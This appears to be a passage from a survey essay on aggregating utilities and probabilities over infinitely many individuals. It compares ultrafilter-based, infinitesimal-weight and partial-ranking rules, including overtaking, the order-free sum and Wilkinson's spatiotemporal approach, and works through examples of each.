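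For an infinite group, Herzberg constructs f from an ultrafilter, in the same way as the score above. The resulting rule is finitely anonymous, and no finite subgroup determines the group's probabilities. As Herzberg says, this rule is not based on an integral in his sense, which requires countably additive weights. He also shows that no countably additive rule on a countably infinite group is finitely anonymous.

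With finitely additive weights, the rule is an integral, as is every rule that satisfies the two conditions. If two events cannot both occur, the group's probability that one of them occurs is the sum of its probabilities for each. So f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) for any two lists of probabilities a and b whose sum never exceeds 1. Since f is also nonnegative, it extends to a nonnegative linear function on all bounded lists. The rounding argument used earlier for L then shows that f is the integral with respect to the weights f(1_S), where 1_S is the list with 1 for members of S and 0 for everyone else.

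Herzberg states that the standard axioms of set theory do not suffice to prove that countably additive rules exist for uncountable groups, and that none exist for a group of the smallest uncountable size. These claims hold only if every individual has weight 0, because a weighted sum over countably many members of an uncountable group is countably additive and always exists. But finite anonymity forces every weight to be 0, so the result rules out countably additive weights as a way to treat the members of such groups alike.

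Michael Nielsen (2019) also studied linear pooling of infinitely many finitely additive probability measures. McCarthy and colleagues describe his result as equivalent to Herzberg's, but derived from analogues of Pareto indifference and Pareto weak preference. If so, his pooling rules are integrals in the same finitely additive sense.

Unanimity is harder to defend for beliefs than for preferences. In an example from McCarthy and colleagues, someone draws a ball from an urn containing one red, one yellow and one blue ball. One person sees that it isn't red, and another sees that it isn't yellow. Each gives blue a probability of one half, but anyone who knew what both had seen would be certain that the ball was blue. McCarthy and colleagues reply that the Pareto conditions apply only when the group has nothing but its members' judgements to go on, or when the members have already shared their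 evidence.

The 1/i example has a counterpart here. If individual i gives an event probability 1/i, everyone thinks it could happen, but a finitely anonymous rule of this kind gives it probability 0.

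## Third position: infinitesimal weights

Equal weights for infinitely many individuals had to be zero because enough copies of any positive real number add up to more than any fixed total. This is the Archimedean property of the real numbers. The third position replaces the real numbers with a larger number system that lacks this property, so every individual can have the same positive weight while the total is still 1.

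### Numbers smaller than every positive real number

An ordered field is a number system, such as the rational or real numbers, in which we can add, subtract, multiply, divide and compare sizes by the usual rules. Some ordered fields contain all the real numbers and also infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than every positive real number. *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* (Halpern 2010) describes the smallest such field, which adds a single infinitesimal ε to the real numbers. In this field 3 + 2ε is greater than 3 + ε, but both are smaller than 3.001, and 1/ε is greater than every real number.

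The hyperreal numbers, a larger field than the reals, let us score every list of utilities. We fix an ultrafilter on the numbers 1, 2, 3, … whose members, the large sets, are all infinite, and let each infinite sequence of real numbers stand for a hyperreal number. Two sequences stand for the same number if they agree in a large set of places, and one number is greater than another if its sequence is greater in a large set of places. We can always compare two numbers, because exactly one of the three sets of places where the first sequence is greater, equal or smaller is large. We do arithmetic entry by entry.

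The sequence r, r, r, … stands for the real number r. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … stands for a positive infinitesimal e, because its entries are positive and all but finitely many of them lie below any given positive real number. The sequence of reciprocals, 1, 2, 3, …, stands for the infinite number α = 1/e.

### A compromise with equal positive weights

McCarthy and colleagues describe a compromise of this kind for individuals 1, 2, 3, …, where every list of numbers between 0 and 1 is the profile of some option. They use a probability distribution from Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers's *Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011), under which each individual has the same infinitesimal probability. An option's score is the expected utility of an individual drawn at random from this distribution.

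With hyperreal numbers we can calculate the score from the running averages

u₁, (u₁ + u₂)/2, (u₁ + u₂ + u₃)/3, …

The second position involved finding the limit of this sequence of averages. In the third, the whole sequence represents a number, which is the score. If individual i alone gains one unit, the nth average rises by 1/n for every n ≥ i, so the score rises by the infinitesimal e. If everyone gains one unit, the score rises by 1.

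This compromise satisfies strong Pareto. If individual i gains and nobody loses, every average from place i onwards rises, and those places form a large set. It also satisfies finite anonymity, for the same reason as the long-run average does. The ranking is complete and transitive, and the score is linear, so the independence axiom holds. No real-valued score can satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, so the compromise must violate continuity, the only one of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms it violates.

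McCarthy and colleagues use the example to show that a compromise can satisfy all their Pareto conditions and still have no extension to unbounded profiles. (Their fourth condition, for individuals who cannot rank two options, holds trivially because every individual here can rank every pair.) They let the compromise take only finite values, meaning values below some whole number. Suppose L extended it to all lists of real numbers and gave every nonnegative list a nonnegative value. The list (1, 2, …, n − 1, n, n, n, …) has running averages that approach n, so its value is infinitely close to n and therefore above n − 1. The list (1, 2, 3, …) is at least as high in every entry, so its value would have to exceed n − 1 for every n, which is impossible for a finite value.

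The obstacle disappears if we also allow infinite values. The running averages of (1, 2, 3, …) are 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and so on, so its score is the infinite number (α + 1)/2. Any positive real probability of such an option then outweighs every bounded gain.

### What equal weights imply in practice

Suppose a policy costs each of a thousand individuals one unit and gives everyone else 0.01 units. Its score is

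0.01 × (1 − 1000e) − 1000e = 0.01 − 1010e,

which is positive because e is smaller than 0.01/1010. So the policy is an improvement, as it was under the long-run average. If one individual loses a unit and nothing else changes, the score is −e and the change is for the worse, whereas the long-run average was indifferent. When a policy affects only finitely many people, the compromise ranks it by the ordinary sum of their gains and losses. It can therefore distinguish between two policies whose effects end after 10,000 generations.

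The gains of 1/i that the long-run average ignored now count. Their sum grows without bound, so their score is greater than 1000e. The compromise therefore prefers them to a gain of 1,000 units for individual 1 alone, although their total reaches 1,000 only after about 10⁴³⁴ individuals. Gains of 1/i² sum to about 1.645, and their score is just under 1.645e.

Infinitesimal weights don't reverse any strict ranking given by the average. A gain of one millionth of a unit for everyone still ranks above a gain of 1,000,000/i for each person i, because the second has an infinitesimal score. A large enough infinite group always outweighs a finite one, however small the gain per person.

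### Averages first, then sums

A simpler rule without infinitesimals has many of the same consequences. It ranks two options by their long-run averages and, if these are equal, by the sum of the individual differences. McCarthy and colleagues call such rankings lexicographic because they work like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The table compares the two methods.

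| Change | Long-run average | Sum of gains | Score with infinitesimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual 1 loses 1 | 0 | −1 | −e |
| A thousand lose 1 each, all others gain 0.01 | 0.01 | not needed | 0.01 − 1010e |
| Individual i gains 1/i² | 0 | about 1.645 | just under 1.645e |
| Individual i gains 1/i | 0 | infinite | infinitesimal, but above ke for every whole number k |
| Odd-numbered individuals gain 1, even-numbered ones lose 1 | 0 | alternates between 1 and 0 | e or 0, depending on the ultrafilter |

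The two-stage rule satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity wherever the averages exist, and it needs no ultrafilter. But it leaves some pairs unranked, including the one in the last row. The infinitesimal score ranks that pair, but the result depends on whether the ultrafilter contains the set of odd places or the set of even places.

Every finite hyperreal number is infinitely close to exactly one real number, its standard part. Benci and colleagues point out that the standard parts of their probabilities are finitely additive and agree with natural density wherever it exists. The compromise with infinitesimal weights therefore also works in two stages. It first ranks options by an average of the kind the second position uses, then uses the infinitesimal remainder to break ties.

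Benci and colleagues report that the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti knew infinitesimal probabilities were possible but rejected them as "a useless complication of language", preferring finitely additive probabilities. In a compromise, however, the infinitesimal part determines whether a harm to one person counts at all.

### Giving up continuity

Let x give everyone one unit, let y be the status quo, and let z take one unit from individual 1, whose weight is the infinitesimal e. Continuity requires some lottery between x and z to be as good as y. A lottery that yields x with probability p and z otherwise has the score p − (1 − p)e, which is negative if p = 0 and positive for every real p above 0. So no real p makes the lottery as good as y.

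Using another number system would not restore continuity. Suppose a compromise satisfies independence, strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Let x give everyone utility 1, let y give 1 to individual 1 and 0 to everyone else, and let z give everyone 0. By strong Pareto, x is better than y and y is better than z. If continuity held, y would be as good as a lottery that yields x with some probability p > 0 and z otherwise. This lottery gives everyone an expected utility of p. Now choose n greater than 1/p and consider a second lottery, which gives 1 to one of the first n individuals, chosen with equal chances, and 0 to everyone else. By finite anonymity, each of its outcomes is as good as y, so by independence the lottery is too. But it gives the first n individuals an expected utility of 1/n, which is less than p, and everyone else 0. By strong Pareto, the first lottery is better than the second,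 which contradicts both being as good as y, so the compromise must violate continuity.

Some theorists see little loss in this. McCarthy and colleagues describe someone who values fame and love infinitely more than money but still prefers more money to less when the other two are equal. These preferences violate continuity but satisfy independence, which McCarthy and colleagues treat as the central axiom of expected utility. In *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2016) also note that many utility theorists are wary of the Archimedean principle as a constraint on utilities.

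Others think that continuity is needed to justify expected utility. Toby Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) assigns hyperreal values to divergent sums, so that we can compare infinite streams of utility without discounting. In a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that this method violates continuity, which is among the axioms that justify using expected utility. A theorem by McCarthy and colleagues partly answers this objection. It shows that any preferences that satisfy independence, even incomplete ones, have a utility function that respects mixtures, as long as its values may lie in a larger space than the real numbers. Continuity is therefore needed for real-valued utility, but not for every form of expected utility.

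We can also restore a form of continuity by allowing infinitesimal probabilities. In the example, p = e/(1 + e) makes the lottery exactly as good as the status quo. McCarthy and colleagues mention that supporters of infinitesimals may want to rework the theory with probabilities from the larger field. But this helps only if lotteries with infinitesimal probabilities are available.

A more practical objection concerns small real probabilities. Suppose a policy would certainly save a billion people from losing one unit each, but has a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making everyone lose 0.01 units. Its score is 10⁹e − 10⁻¹⁰², which is negative, so the compromise rejects it. The long-run average satisfies continuity but also rejects the policy, because it gives the billion people no weight. Infinitesimal weights give them some weight, but it matters only if the expected averages are exactly equal, which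 will rarely happen for a planner who is uncertain about the long-term effects of policies.

Someone who thinks that a guaranteed benefit to a billion people should outweigh a sufficiently small risk to everyone needs both continuity and positive weights. By the argument above, they have to give up finite anonymity or independence.

### Sums in larger number systems

Equal positive weights can also be derived without lotteries. Pivato (2014), in *Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products*, considers rankings of infinite lists of outcomes, with one outcome for each position. He assumes that the ranking is separable, as in the characterisations of the long-run average, and permutation-invariant, so it doesn't matter who occupies which position. He proves that all positions then share a single utility function, and that adding up its values ranks any two lists that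 differ in finitely many positions.

The utilities in this theorem belong to a linearly ordered abelian group, where we can add, subtract and compare values but may not be able to multiply them. They need not be real numbers. One example is pairs of whole numbers, ordered by the first entry and then by the second. If the first entry counts years of life and the second counts pleasant afternoons, one extra year outweighs any number of afternoons. Everyone still counts equally, because the infinite difference is between two kinds of benefit.

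When lists differ in infinitely many positions, we must give the sum a value even if it diverges. Benci and colleagues say Pivato's construction of utilities for infinite sets is very similar to their construction of probabilities.

### Infinitesimal probability

Benci and colleagues want a theory of probability in which every set of outcomes has a probability, every possible outcome has a positive probability, and a lottery with infinitely many tickets can be fair. Their axioms determine the probability of a set from its conditional probabilities within finite sets. In a fair lottery on the numbers 1, 2, 3, …, each ticket has probability 1/α. This is the weight e that each individual has in the compromise.

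Part of their argument is that if every ticket has probability zero, each ticket's expected value is zero, however large the prize. The probability that ticket 1 wins, given that one of the first three does, is then 0/0, which is undefined. If each ticket instead has the same infinitesimal probability e, this conditional probability is e/(3e) = 1/3. Similarly, if we restrict the group to individuals 1, 2 and 3, equal infinitesimal weights give each of them a third of the total, as in a finite group, whereas weights of zero don't determine how to divide it.

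Critics have argued that giving every outcome a positive probability conflicts with symmetry. Timothy Williamson considers the probability that every toss in an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses lands heads. Without the first toss, this probability should be twice as large, but the remaining sequence looks physically exactly like the original. If the two probabilities must be equal, they must both be zero. Benci and colleagues reply that the argument mixes two models, one that starts counting at the first toss and another that starts at the second. Parker, in *Symmetry Arguments Against Regular Probability*, argues that their objections to such symmetry arguments fail.

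The corresponding case for a compromise compares a benefit to everyone with a benefit to everyone except individual 1. We can renumber the second group as 1, 2, 3, …, so the two groups look alike, but their weights are 1 and 1 − e. Strong Pareto already requires the first benefit to be better, so the symmetry argument fails against anyone who accepts that principle.

### The choice of ultrafilter

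A more serious difficulty is that the construction requires an ultrafilter. Benci and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can define one explicitly and that uncountably many would work equally well. Sometimes the choice makes only an infinitesimal difference. For example, the even-numbered individuals have weight 1/2 if the ultrafilter contains the set of even places, and 1/2 − e/2 otherwise.

Benci and colleagues show that extra requirements can remove some of this freedom. If we average only over the first n! individuals, for n = 1, 2, 3, …, then for any positive integer k, the individuals numbered by multiples of k together have weight exactly 1/k, because k divides n! whenever n ≥ k.

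In other cases the difference is large. The set of individuals 1, 4 to 7, 16 to 31 and so on, which has no natural density, can have a weight infinitely close to any number from 1/3 to 2/3. The choice of ultrafilter therefore determines whether giving each of its members one unit is better than giving everyone half a unit. Benci and colleagues report Philip Kremer's (2014) result that some set can have a probability infinitely close to any rational number between 0 and 1.

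Kremer suggested that this indeterminacy might be an advantage, since we have no intuition about how probable his set is. Benci and colleagues add that classical probability theory involves a comparable choice, because it must leave some sets without a probability. They see no reason to assume that an infinite lottery has a single best model.

These replies are more convincing for lotteries than for a compromise. Two people who model the same lottery with different ultrafilters can both have an acceptable model. But if the members of a group must act on one ranking, the choice of ultrafilter can decide whose interests prevail, and no member has a reason to accept one ultrafilter rather than another. They could rely only on comparisons that come out the same under every ultrafilter, but that would leave some pairs of options unranked.

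## Fourth position: a partial ranking instead of a single utility function

The third position needs a choice of ultrafilter that the axioms don't determine. Under the fourth position, the compromise keeps only the comparisons that don't depend on that choice. It ranks some pairs of options and leaves the others unranked, so it has no single utility function.

The case for this position is strongest from the point of view of the members who lose. A member who bears a loss only because the group chose one ultrafilter can object that another, equally reasonable choice would have reversed the ranking. Nobody can raise this objection to a comparison that holds for every choice of ultrafilter.

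Giving up completeness also removes the conflict between strong Pareto and Permutation Invariance, under which rearranging the individuals in the same way in two options never changes how the options rank. We can explicitly define partial rankings that satisfy both conditions, which we can't do for Svensson's complete rankings.

### Three partial rankings

Each of the following rules compares options x and y using the list of individual gains from choosing x instead of y. If the options are lotteries, the gains are differences in expected utility.

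- Order-free sum: add up all the gains and, separately, all the losses. If at least one total is finite, x ranks above y if the gains are larger, below y if the losses are larger, and equal to y if they match. If both totals are infinite, x and y are unranked.
- Overtaking: list the individuals in a fixed order and keep a running total of their gains and losses. If the running total never falls below zero from some point on, x ranks at least as high as y.
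- Unanimity over weights: choose a set of admissible weightings. If the weighted total of the gains and losses is at least zero under every weighting in the set, x ranks at least as high as y.

Under overtaking and unanimity, x is strictly better than y if x ranks at least as high as y and y does not rank at least as high as x. Atsumi and von Weizsäcker introduced overtaking criteria in 1965. Economists often call the version above "catching up" and reserve "overtaking" for a stricter version, in which x is better only if the running total is positive from some point on.

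Suppose each odd-numbered individual gains 1 unit and each even-numbered individual loses 1. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, … the running totals are 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so overtaking ranks the change as an improvement. In the order 2, 1, 4, 3, … they are −1, 0, −1, 0, …, so overtaking ranks it as a worsening. The stricter version leaves the change unranked in both orders. But in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, … the running totals are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, …, and even the stricter version ranks the change as an improvement. The order-free sum leaves the change unranked because the total gain and the total loss are both infinite.

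The table compares the rules for five changes. The last column uses all extensions of natural density as the admissible weightings.

| Change | Order-free sum | Overtaking in the order 1, 2, 3, … | Unanimity over extensions of natural density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual 1 loses 100, all others gain 1 | better | better | better |
| Individual 1 loses 1 | worse | worse | equal |
| Odd-numbered gain 1, even-numbered lose 1 | unranked | better | equal |
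| Odd-numbered gain 1,000, even-numbered lose 1 | unranked | better | better |
| Individuals 1, 4 to 7, 16 to 31, … gain 1, all others lose 1 | unranked | unranked | unranked |

Unanimity among weightings depends on which ones are admissible. If only one is admissible, the ranking is complete. If all countably additive weights with total 1 are admissible, we can put all the weight on any individual who loses, so x ranks at least as high as y only if nobody loses. Many sets of weightings lie between these extremes. Suppose a planner is sure only that the discount factor is between 0.9 and 0.99 per generation, and a policy takes c units from the first generation and gives every later generation 1 unit. The later gains are worth 9 units at a factor of 0.9 and 99 units at 0.99. The policy is better than the status quo if c is below 9 and worse if c is above 99. If c is between 9 and 99, the two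 are unranked.

Overtaking is a form of unanimity, because it ranks x at least as high as y exactly when every ultrafilter does. Each ultrafilter gives an infinitesimal score, as in the third position, and ranks x at least as high as y if the running totals are at least zero on a set of places in the ultrafilter. If the totals are negative at only finitely many places, every ultrafilter ranks x at least as high. If they are negative at infinitely many places, some ultrafilter contains that set of places and ranks x lower.

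Similarly, the order-free sum keeps the comparisons on which overtaking gives the same result in every order. If total gains and total losses are both infinite, we can list enough gainers before each loser to keep the running total positive, or enough losers before each gainer to keep it negative. The two approaches differ only when infinitely many gains and losses cancel exactly. Suppose individual 1 loses 1 unit and the others gain 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The sum is 0, but overtaking ranks the change as worse, because in every order the running total is negative once individual 1 appears. Goodman and Lederman consider a tie the intuitive result here.

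### The largest impartial ranking

Goodman and Lederman prove that, under their conditions, the order-free sum leaves no more pairs unranked than it has to. One of these conditions, Permutation Invariance, excludes overtaking. Exchanging individual 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on reverses the odd-even change and leaves the status quo as it was, so Permutation Invariance requires the change and its reverse to compare with the status quo in the same way, which they do not under overtaking. Goodman and Lederman add that if infinitely many people can live in a single generation, there is no natural order in which to count them.

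Their main theorem covers options that each have finitely many different utility levels, and it assumes strong Pareto, Permutation Invariance and Quasi-Independence. Under Quasi-Independence, if x ranks at least as high as y, it still does after we average each individual's utility in x, and likewise in y, with their utility in a third option. If a ranking satisfies all three conditions and places one option at least as high as another, then the order-free sum does too. If the only utility levels are 0 and 1, strong Pareto and Permutation Invariance are enough.

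An example shows why large gains do not help. Suppose x gives each odd-numbered individual 1,000 and each even-numbered individual −1, while the status quo gives everyone 0. Assume that x ranks at least as high as the status quo, and divide the even-numbered individuals into 1,999 infinite groups. Together with the odd-numbered individuals, that makes 2,000 groups. We can exchange the odd-numbered group with any other, so by Permutation Invariance an option that gives 1,000 to any one of the groups and −1 to everyone else is also at least as good as the status quo. By independence, a lottery that picks one of these 2,000 options with equal chances is too. But it gives everyone an expected utility of

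1,000/2,000 − 1,999/2,000 = −0.4995,

so by strong Pareto it is worse than the status quo, a contradiction.

The status quo cannot rank at least as high as x either. If it did, it would also rank at least as high as a coin toss between x and the option with the two groups exchanged, even though the toss gives everyone an expected gain of 499.5 units. So x and the status quo are unranked relative to each other, and the same reasoning applies however large the gains and however small the losses.

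The argument uses Harsanyi's conditions on lotteries, and someone who rejects them can compare more pairs. For example, if the utility levels are 0, 1 and 2, we could first apply the order-free sum to the number of people at level 2 and, only in a tie, to the number at level 1 or above. This ranking satisfies strong Pareto and Permutation Invariance, and it ranks 2 units for every odd-numbered individual above 1 unit for every even-numbered one, a pair that the order-free sum leaves unranked.

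The theorem also fails if an option can have infinitely many utility levels. Suppose each odd-numbered individual gains 1 unit and each even-numbered individual i loses 1/i. The total gain and total loss are both infinite, but Goodman and Lederman construct a larger ranking that satisfies all three conditions and counts this change as an improvement. It favours a change if infinitely many people gain more than some fixed positive amount, while only finitely many people lose more than any given positive amount. Whether a largest ranking exists for such options is an open question.

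Earlier, in 2007, Basu and Mitra described the smallest ranking that satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and a condition on adding the same utilities to both options. This ranking coincides with the order-free sum when each option has finitely many utility levels. The survey *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* calls such rankings core relations, meaning that any ranking with the desired properties must be compatible with them.

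### Harsanyi's theorem without completeness

Unanimity over weights also follows from a version of Harsanyi's theorem. Danan and colleagues let both the individuals and the group have incomplete preferences over lotteries on finitely many outcomes. If such preferences satisfy independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity, a set of utility functions represents them, and one lottery ranks at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

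Danan and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition, Pareto weak preference holds exactly when every utility function in the group's set is a constant plus a weighted sum of individual utility functions, one from each individual's set, with nonnegative weights. If the individuals have complete preferences, each has a single utility function, so the group ranks one option at least as high as another when its weighted sum is at least as high under every weighting in a set. The group's preferences may be more complete than its members', because the group can pick one utility function from each member's set.

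The weights may depend on which utility functions the group picks. In one example, the group uses weights of 3/4 and 1/4 with one of individual 2's utility functions, and 1/4 and 3/4 with another. No single set of weightings applied to both functions reproduces this ranking.

Danan and colleagues extend the theorem to infinitely many individuals by treating the population as one artificial individual, whose set of utility functions contains everyone's utility functions and their weighted averages. Under the technical condition, each of the group's utility functions is a weighted sum of finitely many individuals' utility functions. The condition requires the collection of all such sums, plus constants, to contain its own limits. Without it, the group's utility functions are only guaranteed to be limits of finite sums.

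The earlier example with options O, A, B and C, where no weights exist on any scale, falls under this case. If individuals 0 and i both have weight i, the options' weighted sums are 0, 0, 1 and 1/i. As i grows, these approach the compromise's scores of 0, 0, 1 and 0, but the weights grow without bound.

The fourth Pareto condition of McCarthy and colleagues limits when a group may rank options that its members cannot. In its simplest form, if one individual cannot rank x and y and everyone else is indifferent, the compromise must leave x and y unranked. They describe someone who prefers two units of fame to one of love, and two units of love to one of fame, but cannot rank one unit of fame against one of love. If the choice between one unit of each affects only this person, the group may not rank them either. The condition doesn't determine whether the group's ranking should be complete when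 every member's ranking is.

A group that needs a complete rule can build one from the same set of weightings by using Nascimento's maxmin rule, which scores each option by its least favourable weighting. Suppose the odd-numbered individuals may have a total weight from 0.4 to 0.6, and the even-numbered ones have the rest. Option x gives 1 to the odd-numbered individuals and 0 to the others, and y does the reverse. Requiring all the weightings to agree leaves x and y unranked. The maxmin rule gives both a score of 0.4 and a coin toss between them 0.5, so the group is indifferent between x and y but prefers the toss to either, which violates independence.

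The maxmin rule also requires comparisons of utility levels. If we add 1 to every odd-numbered individual's utility in both options, nobody's preferences change, but x now scores 0.8 and y scores 1. Unanimity uses only gains, so adding constants never affects it.

Another way to keep a complete ranking is to weaken the Pareto condition. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) does this to obtain a single function that treats individuals alike.

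### How many real choices remain unranked

The most serious objection to a partial ranking is that it may not cover the choices people face. Hayden Wilkinson, in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, points out that if the universe contains infinitely many morally valuable events, theories that add up total value cannot compare any of the outcomes real agents choose between. The order-free sum avoids part of this problem by adding only the differences between options. But the total gains and total losses may both be infinite. According to *Chaos, add infinitum*, our actions often have long-lasting effects that we cannot predict. If an action eventually helps infinitely many people by one unit each and harms infinitely many others by the same amount, the order-free sum does not rank it against doing nothing.

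*Infinite utility* (2021) similarly concludes from Amanda Askell's work that a ranking based on persons leaves "most" pairs of infinite worlds unranked. Goodman and Lederman leave open what share of pairs their ranking compares, but we can calculate it for a simple model. Suppose a fair coin decides whether each individual's utility is 0 or 1 in each of two options, x and y. With probability 1, infinitely many people are better off in x and infinitely many are better off in y, so the order-free sum leaves the pair unranked. Overtaking does too, because the running total of x's utility minus y's is a random walk that is positive infinitely often and negative infinitely often. If x instead gives each individual utility 1 with probability 0.6, the running total grows by about 0.1 per person and overtaking ranks x higher, but the order-free sum still leaves the pair unranked.

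Defenders can reply that real options are not random draws. The order-free sum ranks any two options that differ for finitely many individuals, which covers every policy whose effects eventually end. Where it leaves a pair unranked, Goodman and Lederman's theorem shows what a group must give up to do better, at least when there are finitely many utility levels. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, argues that we cannot accept both that a world improves when value rises for every person and that it improves when value rises in every region of space and time. He gives up the first, a Pareto condition, because he argues that keeping it makes options incomparable in many realistic cases. His dissertation, also called *Infinite aggregation* (2021), argues that the resulting theory gives plausible judgements in a range of realistic cases. The theory gives positions in space and time a special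 role, which is itself disputed.

One reply keeps Permutation Invariance and compares expected gains. Suppose someone can save either five people or one, and each distant person is as likely to benefit from one choice as from the other. Every distant person then has an expected gain of zero, and the order-free sum favours saving the five. But this requires an exact balance. If infinitely many distant people have an expected gain of a millionth of a unit and infinitely many others have an expected loss of the same size, the options are unranked again.

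Ranking lotteries in this way while leaving their outcomes unranked raises a further problem. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) combines two principles. Under the first, one lottery is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. Under the second, a weak Pareto condition, a lottery is better if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. Given modest further assumptions, these principles rule out many forms of incompleteness in moral rankings.

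The order-free sum violates the principle about outcomes. Divide the population into four infinite groups, A, B, C and D, and toss a fair coin. Under lottery 1, each person in A and C gets 1.1 units on heads and 0.1 on tails, and each person in B and D gets 0.1 on heads and 1.1 on tails. Under lottery 2, each person in A and B gets 1 unit on heads and 0 on tails, and each person in C and D gets 0 on heads and 1 on tails. Lottery 1 gives every individual better prospects, so it ranks higher. But whichever outcomes of the two lotteries we compare, everyone in one group is worse off by 0.9 under lottery 1 and everyone in the other three is better off, so the order-free sum doesn't rank the outcomes.

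A defender can reject the principle and say that lottery 1 is better because it gives everyone better prospects, even though none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of lottery 2. The group would choose lottery 1 unanimously, but after the coin landed it could not say that the result was better than what lottery 2 would have produced.

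## Points of dispute: ordering, grouping and whether the weights can be specified

Most rules that rank more pairs than the order-free sum use something besides the individuals' utilities, such as an order in which to count people, unequal weights or an ultrafilter. The four positions differ on whether a group may rely on these additions.

### Counting in a particular order

The individuals whose number begins with the digit 1 are 1, 10 to 19, 100 to 199 and so on. They make up exactly 1/9 of the first 9, the first 99 and the first 999 individuals. But they make up 11 of the first 19, 111 of the first 199 and 1,111 of the first 1,999, and these shares approach 5/9. The share keeps moving between about 1/9 and 5/9, so the set has no natural density, although it is easy to describe.

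We can still give the set a weight by extending the ordinary limit of the shares to a generalised limit, as the earlier Hahn–Banach construction did. Depending on the generalised limit we choose, the weight can be anything from 1/9 to 5/9. Suppose a policy gives each member of the set one unit and takes c units from everyone else. The policy is an improvement when c is below 1/8 if the set has weight 1/9, and when c is below 5/4 if it has weight 5/9. For c between 1/8 and 5/4, the ranking depends on which generalised limit we choose.

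Weights that agree with natural density wherever it exists can give the set of individuals whose numbers begin with 1 any weight from 0 to 1. Such weights can be built from the individuals numbered from n to 1.01n instead of the first n. If a set has density d, its share of this window also tends to d. When n is 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and so on, everyone in the window has a number beginning with 1, and when n is 5,000, 50,000 and so on, nobody does. A generalised limit of the window shares along the first sequence gives the set weight 1, one along the second gives it weight 0, and mixtures of the two give every weight in between. According to *On the limits of comparing subset sizes within ℕ* (2024), extending natural density gives a set like this a weight between the lower and upper limits of its shares of the first n individuals. That is true of generalised limits of those shares, but not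 of every extension. *Range of density measures* (2013) works out the possible values for any set.

More specific rules leave less freedom in choosing weights. For example, we can count individual i as 1/i of a person when we compute the shares. Each block of individuals whose numbers begin with 1 (10 to 19, 100 to 199 and so on) then adds about ln 2 to a total that grows by about ln 10 with every extra digit, so the set of all these individuals has weight ln 2/ln 10, or about 0.301. This method agrees with natural density wherever that exists, but it doesn't assign a weight to every set either, because the share of individuals whose number of digits begins with 1 again swings between 1/9 and 5/9.

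All these weights depend on the numbering. If we relist the population with the members of the leading-digit set in places 10, 20, 30 and so on, and everyone else in the remaining places, the set now has density 1/10. Other lists give it any density from 0 to 1. Relisting can also change the density of sets that already have one. If we list two odd-numbered individuals before each even-numbered one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, …), the density of the even-numbered individuals falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A policy that gives each of them 3 units and takes 2 units from each odd-numbered individual then has an average gain of −1/3 instead of 1/2, although each individual's gain or loss is the same.

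Countably additive weights avoid this problem if each individual keeps their own weight when we reorder the list. But then something other than the list, such as different probabilities of existing, has to explain why the weights differ. Unlike with the order-free sum, we need a reason to prefer one list if we use long-run averages, overtaking or infinitesimal weights.

One could instead try to make a rule indifferent to as many rearrangements as possible, but Strong Pareto limits how many. If some individual never returns to their original place however often we repeat a rearrangement, indifference to it leads to the same contradiction as indifference to shifting everyone one place to the right. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams*, finds that the largest groups of permitted rearrangements involve ultrafilters. This approach therefore still requires an arbitrary choice.

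The list matters less when gains are unrelated to position. If each individual's gain is an independent random draw from the same distribution, then for any list we fix before the draws, the long-run average equals the distribution's mean with probability 1. The dispute is therefore about policies whose effects vary systematically across the population.

### Position in space and time

Since time alone can't order the people in an infinite generation, we could count outwards from a starting point in space and time. Wilkinson examines a rule called spatiotemporal expansionism that does this. For each radius r, we subtract the second outcome's value from the first's at every point within distance r of the starting point, treating time as a fourth dimension, and add up the differences. The first outcome is better if this sum is positive for all sufficiently large r, whichever starting point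 we use. The rule satisfies finite anonymity and doesn't discount anyone for being far away.

Relativity causes trouble for this rule. Wilkinson imagines a planet called Erid, where happy lives will begin at regular intervals forever. A visiting spacecraft would set the planet moving without making anyone better or worse off. From the point of view of the unvisited planet, the moving one gets further away in space as well as in time, and its clocks run slow, so its lives enter the sum later. If it moves at four fifths of the speed of light, a radius that includes 1,000 lives on the unvisited planet includes only about 470 on the moving one. The rule therefore ranks staying away above visiting.

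In the moving planet's reference frame, the numbers are reversed and visiting is better. Any difference in speed has this effect, and no experiment can show which planet is at rest. Wilkinson rejects two simple repairs. If each judge uses their own velocity, an outcome can become better just because the judge speeds up. If we require judges at all velocities to agree, the rule leaves even the Erid case unranked.

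Frank Arntzenius discusses two other repairs in a 2014 paper and credits the first to Cian Dorr. The first uses regions that contain every point a signal could pass through on its way from one event to another without travelling faster than light. All observers agree on such a region once the two events are fixed, but they have no common way to choose the events. The second replaces ordinary distance with the spacetime interval, which in one dimension of space is the square of the distance minus the square of the time (with the speed of light set to 1). All observers agree on the interval, but it is zero between a light ray's starting point and every other point along the ray, so even the smallest region defined this way can contain infinitely many lives.

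Wilkinson keeps the spacetime interval but uses starting points in the agent's past. He assumes that a choice changes only what lies in the agent's causal future, meaning the points that a signal no faster than light could reach. If the starting point is one unit of time before the choice, a light signal sent at the moment of choice travels a distance t in time t, and the size of its interval from the starting point is (t + 1)² − t² = 2t + 1. This grows with t, so each region covers only a finite part of the agent's future. If a finite region holds only finite value, the sum is finite. Wilkinson's rule ranks one outcome above another if some starting point gives a positive finite sum for all sufficiently large regions and no starting point gives a negative one.

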